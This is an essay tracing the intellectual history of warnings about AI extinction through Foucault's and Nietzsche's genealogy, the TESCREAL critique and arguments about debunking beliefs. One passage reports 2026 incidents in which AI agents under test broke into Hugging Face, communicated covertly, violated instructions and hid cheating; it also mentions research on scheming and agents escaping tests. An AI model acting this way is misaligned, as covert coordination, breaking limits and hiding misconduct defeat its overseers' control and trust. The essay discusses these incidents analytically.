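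By November 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a warning about extinction and the British government had held a summit on frontier AI. Around the time of the summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether an abused woman threatened with explicit deepfakes did not face something existential "for her". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes this as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety. It is also a sign that people concerned with other harms now had to adapt, because Harris used the vocabulary of extinction to talk about deepfakes.

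### Critics who report being shut out

Some researchers who study the present harms of AI now say they are the ones who cannot get a hearing. Burrell and Metcalf (2024), in *Introduction for the special issue*, argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. They collected papers about power in AI that had been hard to publish, and asked the contributors for the reviews those papers had received. Metcalf told Hendrix that many reviewers had advised against naming power, or complained that a paper was negative about the community or generalised too much.

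This reports a specific prohibition, but the evidence is weak. The editors chose papers that had met resistance, so they could not say how often similar papers get through. The contributors also reviewed one another's work for the special issue. Some of the earlier reviewers may have been right that a paper generalised too much.

Definitions can exclude people even when no reviewer is hostile. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers the simple view that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on biased hiring software would qualify under that definition, but researchers and organisations in AI safety often describe the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that describing it this way drives away people who would otherwise help.

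The people who warn of extinction have only partly swapped places with their critics. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read research papers before release and mostly commented on how the papers would come across. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If they are right, a company can warn of catastrophe in public while making it hard for its own staff to publish the details. The old diagnosis is also still in use. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* likens Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone, to the spirit-seers whom Kant mocked. But the essayist also argues that their prediction depends on machines having real intentions.

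By the autumn of 2026 the circle at the top was small and very official. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei addressed the UN Security Council in September, and six companies signed a White House accord on safety practices a few days later. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials are settling AI governance in private, while polls show that 57% of Americans favour immediate federal regulation and 63% favour a pause. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, makes the same complaint on behalf of governments of the Global South, and objects that no public authority will receive reports under the accord. These critics think the danger is real, but they object to the ritual, in Foucault's sense, that determined who was in the room and whose signature counted.

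There are counterexamples. American union bodies and Christian organisations signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside groups that campaign about extinction. President Trump has called the alarm about AI a "hoax", so people who raise it do not have the same standing everywhere.

### The argument that the machines did the persuading

All of this could be true and still not explain why the warnings gained standing. Perhaps people began to take them seriously because AI systems got much better and some misbehaved.

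The events of 2026 lend this explanation considerable support. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They had communicated secretly through message boards, and they violated instructions and covered up cheating, as Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* recounts. The UN's scientific panel on AI said the incident exposed an "unravelling" of safeguards, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. At a New York conference in September, experts cited that summer's incidents to argue that loss of control was no longer hypothetical, as El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections* reported.

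Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues against the idea that companies invented the fear to sell products or capture regulation. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human control, at 10% or more. He adds that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is a strong reply to writers such as Ball, who in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. It is a weaker reply to Ahmed and colleagues, who never claimed that the industry invented the fear and trace it to a community older than most of the companies.

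It is also a problem for the argument from incidents. If these people believed in the danger before the machines existed, the incidents cannot be why they believe it. At most, the incidents explain why other people started listening. People also interpret the incidents differently. The writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still consider powerful, badly contained software a real danger.

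### Telling the explanations apart

The incidents of 2026 cannot have produced a statement and a summit in 2023, though the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 might have. A finer test would survey the same researchers more than once, since a single survey like Alexander's cannot show what preceded a change of mind. If researchers with no ties to the forums, institutes or funders changed their minds soon after a new model or an incident, that would suggest that the machines influenced them. If the change followed invitations, fellowships or grants, that would suggest that the community did.

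Another test is to compare dangers. Wang points out that automated systems were causing documented harm long before generative AI. If evidence alone gave standing to a warning, one would expect the first summit to have been about those harms. One reply is that governments sensibly give more attention to a small chance of an enormous loss. The comparison therefore needs dangers of similar size, such as engineered pandemics. Researchers could then ask whether the better-organised warning or the one with better evidence gained more standing.

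The complaint about reviewers is the easiest to check. An editor could send out two versions of the same paper, one that names the power of AI companies and one that makes the point in neutral terms, and compare the verdicts. Another test is what happens when evidence goes against a warning. Transformer describes a paper arguing that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own, risk repeating the mistakes of scientists who believed they had taught language to apes. If such findings failed to hold up and the warnings lost standing as a result, that would be a good sign that evidence matters.

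The two explanations conflict only if someone claims that the warnings would have risen just as far without better machines, or without the forums and institutes. Both the machines and the community were probably necessary. When the machines arrived, the community already had an argument and people trained to make it. The machines then gave computer scientists something to study. In 2014 nobody could test whether a capable AI system would evade its overseers, but by 2026 researchers could put one in a test environment and count how often it did.

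That brought part of the argument into the true. The claim that AI agents sometimes break out of their tests is now an ordinary empirical claim that an engineer can confirm or refute. The claim that such systems will end humanity is less firmly in the true. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, still objects that people discuss it without quantifiable evidence. Her standard may be sensible, or it may be one that no true warning of extinction could meet in time.

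## Genealogy as the study of descent and emergence

The signatories of the 2023 warning about extinction inherited their argument from several sources, including writers who hoped for what the signatories feared. Foucault used a method called genealogy to trace this kind of inheritance. He took it from the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche, who asked in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887) how Europeans had come by their ideas of good, evil and guilt.

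### Nietzsche on punishment

Nietzsche was arguing with his former friend Paul Rée, and with English writers who explained morality by its usefulness. On their account, people first praised unselfish acts because they benefited from them, then forgot the reason but continued to praise them. Nietzsche thought these writers had taken a purpose that made sense to them and assumed it was the origin of morality. He used the example of punishment to explain the mistake.

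Nietzsche argues that how a practice began and what people now use it for are separate matters. Whoever gains control of a practice gives it a new purpose, and often obscures the old one. A modern judge may say that punishment exists to deter crime, but this does not show that people invented it for that reason.

Nietzsche separates the procedure of punishment, a fixed sequence of acts in which somebody suffers, from its meaning, which changes while the procedure lasts. He lists about a dozen meanings punishment has had, among them making the offender harmless, compensating the victim, frightening everybody else, and celebrating over a beaten enemy. He thought that by his own day so many of these had combined that nobody could say for certain why people punish.

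Nietzsche guessed that punishment began with debt. A creditor who could not get his money back could take his satisfaction by hurting the debtor, and the German word *Schuld* still means both guilt and debt. His evidence was thin, but even if he was wrong about debt, his argument that a practice's current purpose does not explain its origin would still hold. The argument also applies to warnings about AI. Some companies may now find it useful to warn of extinction, but that does not explain why anyone first thought of doing so.

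### Origin, descent and emergence

Foucault set out what he had learned from Nietzsche in *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (1971, translated in 1977). According to *The Illusion of Influence* (2019), he wrote the essay between 1967 and 1970, about the same time as he was working on *The Archaeology of Knowledge*. He built it on three German words usually translated as "origin".

*Ursprung* means an origin that is supposed to contain a thing's essence. Someone who looks for an *Ursprung* assumes that this essence existed before history interfered with it, and that the thing was at its best when it was new. Foucault replied that a historian who looks closely finds no such essence, only something that people put together bit by bit from foreign materials. Scholars' devotion to truth, for example, came partly from their rivalries and their hatred of one another. Beginnings also tend to be undignified,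 and Foucault quotes Nietzsche's joke that anyone who tries to trace man back to a divine birth will find a monkey at the entrance.

*Herkunft* means descent, in the sense of family or stock. The further back one follows a family, the more ancestors one finds, and Foucault speaks of "numberless beginnings". On this view, the modern scholar is partly descended from the clerk who kept the files and the lawyer who pleaded a case, and traces of both remain in the scholar's apparently disinterested attention to facts. This inheritance includes mistakes and accidents. Foucault compared it to an unstable pile full of cracks, and warned against picturing it as a possession that grows more solid with time.

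*Entstehung* means emergence, the moment when something arises. Foucault thought that things emerge from a contest between forces, and that none of the contestants can take credit for the result. Rules have no purpose of their own, so people who take them over can turn them against those who made them. His examples of a historical event therefore include a reversal in a relation of forces and "the appropriation of a vocabulary turned against those who had once used it". He refused to define an event as a treaty or a battle.

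Foucault admitted that Nietzsche did not always keep the three words apart and often used *Ursprung* and *Herkunft* interchangeably. *I am simply a Nietzschean* disputes this, because Nietzsche writes of the long history of the *Herkunft* of responsibility, and an origin cannot have a long history. If that is right, Nietzsche used the words more consistently than Foucault allowed, which does not weaken the distinction.

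A more serious difficulty is Foucault's claim that history is always the same drama, "the endlessly repeated play of dominations". This is hard to reconcile with his view, in the same essay, that history has no constants. A historian who is sure of finding domination everywhere will also miss cases where people simply borrowed an idea or were persuaded by one. It is safer to look for struggle without assuming it is there.

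### Three uses of history

Foucault reversed the aims of the three kinds of history that Nietzsche had described in 1874: one that venerates great models, one that preserves local roots, and one that judges the past.

Foucault used the word "parodic" for history that reverses veneration of the past. Historians had given the French revolutionaries Roman costumes and the Romantics knights' armour, and the genealogist brings out so many costumes that people notice they are wearing one. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits to genetic engineering in 1975. A genealogist writing a parodic history would ask how well the AI researchers fitted the biologists' role. The biologists were mostly setting rules for their own laboratories, while much of the leading AI research was already happening inside companies.

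Foucault said that the dissociative use of history is meant to break up our identity, not to discover its roots. People look into their past to find out who they are, and a genealogist shows them several ancestors at odds with one another.

The sacrificial use of history is directed at the historian. Foucault thought that anyone who examines the wish to know will find passion, malice and something of the inquisitor in it. He quotes Nietzsche's remark that humanity may perish from its passion for knowledge, which reads strangely beside the 2023 warnings about AI. Nietzsche was thinking of people who would rather know than survive, and Foucault used the remark to deny that the seeker of knowledge is ever neutral. This commits genealogists to admitting where they stand and having the ancestry of their own ideas traced too.

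### Geuss's test

The philosopher Raymond Geuss contrasts genealogy with tracing a pedigree in his essay "Nietzsche and Genealogy" (1994). His example of a pedigree is that of the sceptre Agamemnon holds in the *Iliad*. The god Hephaestus made it for Zeus, and it passed through Hermes and a line of kings to Agamemnon, whose authority it supports. A pedigree is meant to honour something. It starts from a single origin that is the source of the thing's value, and follows an unbroken line in which each step preserves or increases that value.

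A genealogy in Geuss's sense has many beginnings, and where the lines of descent meet, someone usually changes the meaning of what they take over. Geuss's main example is Nietzsche's account of Christianity, in which Jesus taught a way of living without resentment and Paul attached to Jesus's name a nearly opposite doctrine of sin and redemption. One could describe this history without trying to raise or lower Christianity's standing.

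Geuss had flattering family trees in mind when he wrote about pedigrees. Critics more often write the reverse, a history that condemns something by tracing it in an unbroken line to a single shameful source. The two differ only in their verdict, so it makes sense to call both pedigrees. To test whether a history is a pedigree, one asks how many beginnings it has, whether anybody changed the inheritance along the way, and whether the historian relies on the beginning to praise or condemn what exists now.

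### The fear of machines, 1863 to 2014

Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper in 1863. He argued, half joking, that machines were evolving much faster than animals and that humans were breeding them. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be well looked after. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and in his novel *Erewhon* (1872) the inhabitants have got rid of all their recent ones. Butler thought machines could come to dominate people through natural selection, without being clever or wanting anything.

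In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. Turing kept Butler's conclusion but not his argument from evolution, and expected machines to take control by out-thinking people.

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener came to the question through gunnery research during the Second World War, when he worked on predicting the flight of enemy aircraft. He later founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In a 1960 essay, which Wang quotes, Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines became more efficient. His main worry was that a machine may act too fast for anyone to interfere, so its makers should give it exactly the purpose they want. He imagined a computer trained on war games that would win on points but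 sacrifice the country's survival. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in the same journal a few months later that a machine has no will and only carries out its programmers' intentions.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing at Bletchley Park, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Good hoped for this, and his paper opens by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine. He dealt with the danger in a proviso that the machine be docile enough. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

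Meanwhile nuclear weapons had made extinction a subject of research. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan, who worked on the theory that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the earth, estimated that extinction would prevent some 500 trillion future lives. A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit, who like Sagan was not writing about machines, argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than a war killing 99 per cent of people, and that the difference between those two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the war killing 99 per cent.

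Optimists brought most of these lines together. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of their bodies and minds. A group of American transhumanists who called themselves extropians started a magazine in 1988 and soon after an email list, where subscribers discussed living indefinitely and copying minds into computers. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge cited Good when he predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and bring the human era to an end. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote to the extropians' list in the 1990s.

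As a teenager, Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to bring it about. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligence would not be friendly unless somebody worked out how to make it friendly, and the institute turned to that problem. It ran a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This is the clearest example in this history of what Foucault calls emergence, because Yudkowsky took the vocabulary of people who were impatient for superintelligence and used it to tell them to be afraid. The struggle was mild, however. People argued on mailing lists and Yudkowsky changed his mind, which is hard to see as domination.

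Bostrom supplied the framework. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of a critical book on his work, describes how his 2002 essay on existential risk sorted disasters into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". Superintelligence came fourth among the bangs, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. Like the nuclear theorists, he measured disasters by the future they would destroy, and he dated the first human-made existential risks to 1945. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote the main chapter on AI for a collection that Bostrom co-edited, alongside chapters on asteroids and nuclear war. Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence combined Good's intelligence explosion with a version of Wiener's problem about purposes.

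Foucault said that a genealogist must also record what failed to appear, and several things dropped out of this history. Butler's plan to destroy the machines disappeared for a long time. Wiener also worried about work, and in 1949 he wrote to warn the trade union leader Walter Reuther about automatic factories, but that concern developed separately. Genocide was excluded by definition, since it does not end humanity as a whole. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a research database contained 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. *Endgame Philosophy* reports that a 2020 search of the same database found 7,166 papers on genocide.

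Some links between these people are stronger than others. Turing read Butler, Good worked with Turing, and Vinge cited Good. It is less clear that anyone on the mailing lists got the problem of purposes from Wiener. Writers on AI safety may have adopted him as an ancestor later, and they are writing a pedigree when they quote him to show that their concern is as old as computing.

### The TESCREAL bundle

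The best-known critical history is "The TESCREAL Bundle", which Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They ask why so many companies treat building artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an unquestioned goal. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means a system that equals or exceeds people at most tasks. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test such an undefined system for safety. They trace the goal of building AGI to values rooted in Anglo-American eugenics, a movement that sought to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

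The acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman machines fairly soon. Modern cosmism is close to extropianism. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community to improve people's reasoning. Gebru and Torres treat the seven as one bundle because they share ancestors, members and the hope of a technological utopia.

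Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their history of eugenics as having two waves. Globaia distinguishes them as improvement imposed by the state and improvement chosen by individuals. Julian Huxley, the biologist who did most to popularise the word "transhumanism", connects the two waves. A University of Fribourg article confirms that he went on promoting eugenics after the Second World War and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia's claim that he developed transhumanism while he was president is slightly off, since the passage it quotes dates from 1957, before his presidency.

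More recent evidence includes Bostrom's 2002 list of dangers, which included "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, though he thought other technologies would make it irrelevant. Torres's Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* drew attention to an old mailing-list message in which Bostrom had made a racist claim about intelligence. Bostrom apologised for it in 2023.

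Some of this is genealogy by Geuss's test. Gebru and Torres follow particular people from one movement to another, and find beginnings that the movements' members would rather not publicise. The idea of a second wave also allows for a change of meaning, because a policy that governments once forced on people became something a person might choose.

The claim about roots is much closer to an inverted pedigree, in which a bad value is passed down intact from one source. Gebru and Torres start from the old eugenicists and say that their discriminatory attitudes are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are also critical of extinction talk, call the paper a "normative mapping" of its ideological origins, and "normative" seems the right word. A pedigree can be accurate, and calling the claim one leaves open whether a belief's ancestry counts against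 it.

The test does show which ancestors are missing. Neither Wiener's problem about purposes nor Sagan's arithmetic has an obvious source in eugenics. Effective altruism descends in part from Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should give far more to famine relief, and many of its early members cared mainly about poverty. Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that they set out to explain why people want to build AGI, and that the fear of it needs a different history. Readers who use "TESCREAL" to explain that fear cannot give the same reply.

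### What the critics object to

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Their argument is possible only because they agree that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. Foucault would have called this a discursive formation, which can exist without a common ancestor.

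Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other stars. Brennan also thinks the disagreement about priorities is mostly factual, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever they believe about future generations. The essay appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, but the point about bundling doesn't depend on who makes it. A survey asking members of each movement about the beliefs of the other six could test that point.

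James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object from the left. They regard the bundle as a kind of conspiracy theory that lets critics dismiss a varied group of thinkers without reading them, and they want a left-wing futurism of their own. They were still contesting the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025). Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which he founded with Bostrom, so he too is defending associates. "Conspiracy theory" is too strong, since nearly all the labels fit Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and one can point out that people in several movements know one another without alleging a plot. The difficulty is that a historian who starts with Bostrom and Yudkowsky and works backwards will find that the movements overlap because she chose two men who fit nearly all of them.

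*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, traces the ancestry of the critics' ideas, as the critics had done with the transhumanists. It follows the complaint that transhumanism and related movements promise a secular heaven back to Christian arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about whether history is heading for a golden age. The post calls this a "genealogy", but it follows a single line back to an embarrassing source, so it is not a genealogy in Geuss's sense.

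Torres's own past makes a better genealogy. They were once a longtermist. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes their definition of existential risk from that time, which was anything that would permanently stop us from using most of the energy available in the cosmos to create enormous amounts of what we value. Like Yudkowsky, Torres learned the vocabulary from believers and later used it against them.

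## What a genealogy can show about a belief

Some critics trace the fear of AI to transhumanists, and some effective altruists trace the critics' ideas to old religious arguments. Both groups seem to expect a belief's origins to count against it. Philosophers disagree about whether they can. Debunkers argue that a belief is unjustified if its history shows that whatever produced it does not track the truth. Those who argue from contingency say only that people should hold the belief less firmly, since they could easily have believed something else. Foucault's defenders say his histories show what people could change but do not settle whether a belief is true.

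### The genetic fallacy

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. People now use it mostly for the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its origin. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) opens with a good example, despite its title. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban. German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and Hitler gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. The claim that smoking causes cancer is true despite its association with the Nazis.

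In a 1938 book, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach argued that how someone arrived at a theory and whether the theory is well supported are separate questions. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, gives Reichenbach's likely motive. The Nazis had condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after they had driven him from his post in Berlin. By the same reasoning, even if Gebru and Torres are right that the goal of building AGI descends from eugenics, whether AGI would be dangerous would remain an open question.

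*How genealogies can affect the space of reasons* (Queloz, 2018) argues that the genetic fallacy lies in drawing conclusions from irrelevant facts about how something began, but some facts about origins are relevant. A democratic decision has authority because people reached it by the proper procedure. Catholic clergy claim an authority passed down from the Apostles through an unbroken line of bishops, so a historian who found a gap in that line would directly undermine the claim. The authority of the 2023 statement on extinction also depends partly on its origins. It contains no argument, so much of its weight comes from who signed it and why. A reader who learned that some people had signed under pressure from their employers would have good reason to discount those signatures.

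A belief's origins also matter when we know whether the process that produced it is reliable. Srinivasan believes that she is in a lecture hall because she can see it, and that origin supports her belief.

### The debunking argument

Xenophanes, a Greek philosopher of the sixth century BC, observed that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. He was suggesting that the Greeks pictured their gods as human only because they were human themselves. The gods might still look like people, but the Greeks no longer seem to have any reason for thinking so. Srinivasan sees little in modern debunking arguments that Xenophanes had not already thought of. Written out in full, with a step that debunkers often leave unstated, the argument runs:

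1. People believe a claim because of a certain process.
2. That process would probably have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. They have no other good grounds for believing it.
4. So their belief is unjustified.

A genealogy seems to give reason to be suspicious of a belief, which is weaker than showing that the belief is false. In an essay for the Journal of the History of Ideas blog, Chae quotes the philosopher Brian Leiter's remark that someone who learns that she reached her beliefs in the wrong way ought to be suspicious of them.

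Srinivasan doubts that anyone has explained why such a history should deprive people of knowledge. She thinks the most promising explanation is that they formed the belief by an unsafe method, meaning one that could easily have led them to a false belief. Brainwashing is unsafe even when it happens to implant a truth. But it is hard to say what method a person used. Srinivasan imagines a critic telling her that she is a feminist only because of her education, and that a different education would have given her different views. She would answer that she did not simply believe what she was taught, but reflected on women's experiences, including her own. We cannot decide which of them has described her method correctly without already having a view about whether feminism is right.

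People can have the same quarrel about AI. A critic might say that a young researcher fears superintelligence because she picked up her friends' opinions in a campus reading group, and she might reply that she read the arguments and found them convincing. Someone could equally say that a computer scientist dismisses the danger because his department taught him to distrust claims without data, and he would reply that such distrust is good sense.

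Srinivasan also thinks the debunker's argument may undermine itself. Philosophers who trained at Oxford recently are much more likely than others to accept the principle about unsafe methods. If an accident of education makes a belief unjustified, the debunker should not believe his own principle. She grants that his conclusion could still be true, but he has given his opponents little reason to accept it.

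Her objections work best against people who try to debunk a whole subject, such as morality. They are weaker when someone can examine how a belief was produced separately from whether it is true. For example, an investigator who finds that a drug company published only its favourable trials can discount those trials without first settling whether the drug works.

### How far a genealogy should move a belief

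Discounting the trials would not show that the drug is useless, and a numerical example helps show why. Its figures are invented, and none is an estimate of the risk from AI.

A reader who has heard no expert opinion thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain machine is dangerous. Experts then say that it is. She thinks they are four times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, for example 80% against 20%. In 1,000 such cases, the machine would be dangerous in 100, and the experts would call it dangerous in 80 of those. It would be harmless in the other 900, and they would call it dangerous in 180 of those. So the machine would be dangerous in 80 of the 260 cases in which the experts said it was, or about 31%.

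The same calculation is quicker in odds. The reader starts at odds of 1 to 9 and multiplies by four, the ratio between the two likelihoods, which gives 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13. A genealogy can affect the result by changing the reader's estimate of that ratio.

| Chance of endorsement if the claim is true | Chance of endorsement if it is false | Ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
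| 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| 40% | 80% | ½ | 5% |

If a genealogist shows that the experts would have endorsed the claim just as readily had it been false, perhaps because their grants and friendships depended on endorsing it, the ratio is one. The reader's belief then returns to 10% rather than falling to zero, because she has lost evidence for the claim but gained none against it. More often, a history will show that the experts had other motives as well as evidence. If the ratio was really two, her belief falls to about 18%, still higher than where she started.

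She should go below 10% only if experts are more likely to endorse the claim when it is false. This could happen if a company exaggerated the dangers of a weak product to make it sound powerful. Some critics suspect AI companies of something similar. That accusation is much stronger than saying the companies have an interest in the matter, and it needs its own evidence.

A genealogist can also find out whether experts reached their opinions separately, by tracing who learned from whom. If two experts endorse the claim independently, each with a ratio of four, the reader's odds rise to 16 to 9, or 64%. If the second expert adopted the first one's opinion, the reader should stay at 31%. If many of the 350 people who signed the 2023 statement took their view from the same few writers, their signatures are much weaker evidence than 350 separate judgements. The same applies to sceptics who repeat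 one another.

The calculation does not remove Srinivasan's difficulty. A reader who thinks the claim is absurd will readily believe that experts would endorse it without evidence, and so will choose a low ratio. But the two sides would at least know that they disagree about the ratio.

### What a history seldom supplies

To estimate the ratio, we need to know what the experts would have said if the claim had been false, but historians know only what they did say. A historian can establish from letters and accounts that a foundation paid for someone's fellowship and that he later signed a warning. It is much harder to show that he would not have signed without the fellowship, or that the foundation would have funded the same work if there had been less reason to worry. A motive shows that he was under pressure, but he may also have had good reasons.

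A belief is harder to explain by self-interest when it goes against a person's hopes or leads them to give something up. Eliezer Yudkowsky came to fear the superintelligence he had once hoped for, and Geoffrey Hinton gave up his job at Google. But people also make sacrifices for false beliefs, as members of doomsday sects have done. A researcher could also compare how well the people who warn about AI and the people who dismiss the warnings have predicted things we can now check, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a certain year.

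Both sides have interests. Swoboda and colleagues describe David Thorstad's argument that technology companies talk about existential risk to look safety-minded and to draw attention away from the harm they cause now. They also point out that some signatories of the 2023 statement, including academics and philanthropists, don't share the executives' potential self-interest. On the other side, Nick Clegg was working for Meta when he expressed his doubts, and a company that sells AI has obvious reasons to want the public to be calm about it. Marc Andreessen, who opposes delay, invests in technology. Researchers who study biased software compete for money and attention with researchers who study extinction risk.

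Both sides also have a history, and people who dismiss the danger can trace their view back to Arthur Samuel's reply to Norbert Wiener. None of this shows that Samuel or Clegg was wrong. A critic who mentions who profits from alarm but not who profits from reassurance is only debunking the people he disagrees with. A reader who dismisses both sides' opinions as worthless is no better informed than before she heard them.

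### Arguments that do not need an expert

The easiest way to answer a debunker is to give other grounds for the belief. A mathematician may get the idea for a theorem from a dream, but its origin does not matter once she has a proof. If Hinton's opinion turns out to be no evidence of danger, someone who fears AI only because he does has lost her reason, while someone who has worked through the argument about badly specified goals still has one, provided that the argument is good.

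Swoboda and colleagues use this approach on three popular arguments against worrying about extinction. They say that who made each argument has little or no relevance, and rewrite each one as premises and a conclusion. For example, when they test a premise of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, they come to doubt that fear of extinction drove investment in AI. They add that even if it did, some of the extra money could help to deal with those harms. Readers can check this reasoning, so it hardly matters that one of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute. His job might matter more in judging whether they chose the best arguments to examine.

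Parts of the case for worrying about AI can also be checked this way. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Urbina and others showing that an AI system meant to design medicines could be used to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons. A chemist can examine that result without asking about anybody's motives. Nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence like this, so it is reasonable to ask how the forecasters came to think as they do, and a genealogist can contribute most in such cases, where there is the least evidence.

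### The argument from contingency

A person may have good arguments for a belief and still notice that she finds them good because of how she was brought up. This suggests a different argument, which does not require the process that formed the belief to be corrupt:

1. I hold this belief because of my particular upbringing, education or period.
2. With a slightly different history I would have believed the opposite, and I would have been just as careful and sincere.
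3. I have no independent reason to think that my actual history gave me the better view.
4. So I should be less confident.

A genealogical argument against a belief depends mostly on there being no independent reason to hold it. Srinivasan gives the example of William Paley, who believed that God had designed living things and died four years before Darwin was born. Someone born in 1750 would probably have agreed with Paley, but this is no reason to doubt evolution. We can be fairly sure that Paley would have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence, so we can say we are lucky to have been born later. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck.

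This kind of luck is harder to claim in moral and religious disputes. Srinivasan does not think she could persuade a sincere Catholic theologian by argument alone that homosexuality is permissible. She can call herself the lucky one only by relying on the belief that the theologian disputes. She thinks people can still be justified in believing themselves lucky, and she believes it of her own feminism, but this doesn't help anyone who has already begun to doubt.

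Evidence can settle some disagreements about AI, such as whether AI agents sometimes break out of their tests, just as it settled Paley's question. It is less clear that evidence could settle how much weight to give to a small chance of an enormous loss, because people who have read the same papers still disagree. Someone who came to the subject through LessWrong could easily have come to it through a trade union instead, and vice versa. Both therefore have some reason to be less sure of opinions that no further evidence would change, though the argument does not establish how much less sure they should be.

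Srinivasan adds that some positions do let people see more, and gives the example of what black women may know about race and gender in their society. Similarly, a person rejected by a faulty hiring program may know things about AI that the program's makers missed. But neither that experience nor an executive's seat on the board shows how a superintelligence would behave.

Queloz denies that contingency is an objection to concepts and values. He says that inquiring into a practice's origins may give people reasons to keep it, reasons to abandon it, or neither, and that finding neither need not trouble them. Unlike beliefs, which aim at the truth, concepts are tools, and nobody could choose tools from a standpoint outside all history. Nick Bostrom might have grouped dangers differently in 2002, but that is no argument against the concept of existential risk if the concept helps people to think.

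Queloz also discusses a mistake that the philosopher Nicholas Smyth calls continuity failure. Philip Kitcher explains morality by what it did for groups of 50 to 150 people who met repeatedly. Smyth replies that modern societies do not work like this, so the explanation does not show what morality does for us. Critics make a similar mistake if they say that people warn of extinction today to protect a transhumanist utopia. That may have been a motive on 1990s mailing lists, but it does not follow that it motivates a British official or an American trade unionist now.

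Even a favourable history may justify less than it seems to. *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?* (2024) argues that genealogies which vindicate a practice by showing it is useful are ambiguous about what they give us reasons for. If we could show that every society needs people who raise alarms, that would be a reason to tolerate them, but not to believe any particular alarm.

### Histories that give no verdict

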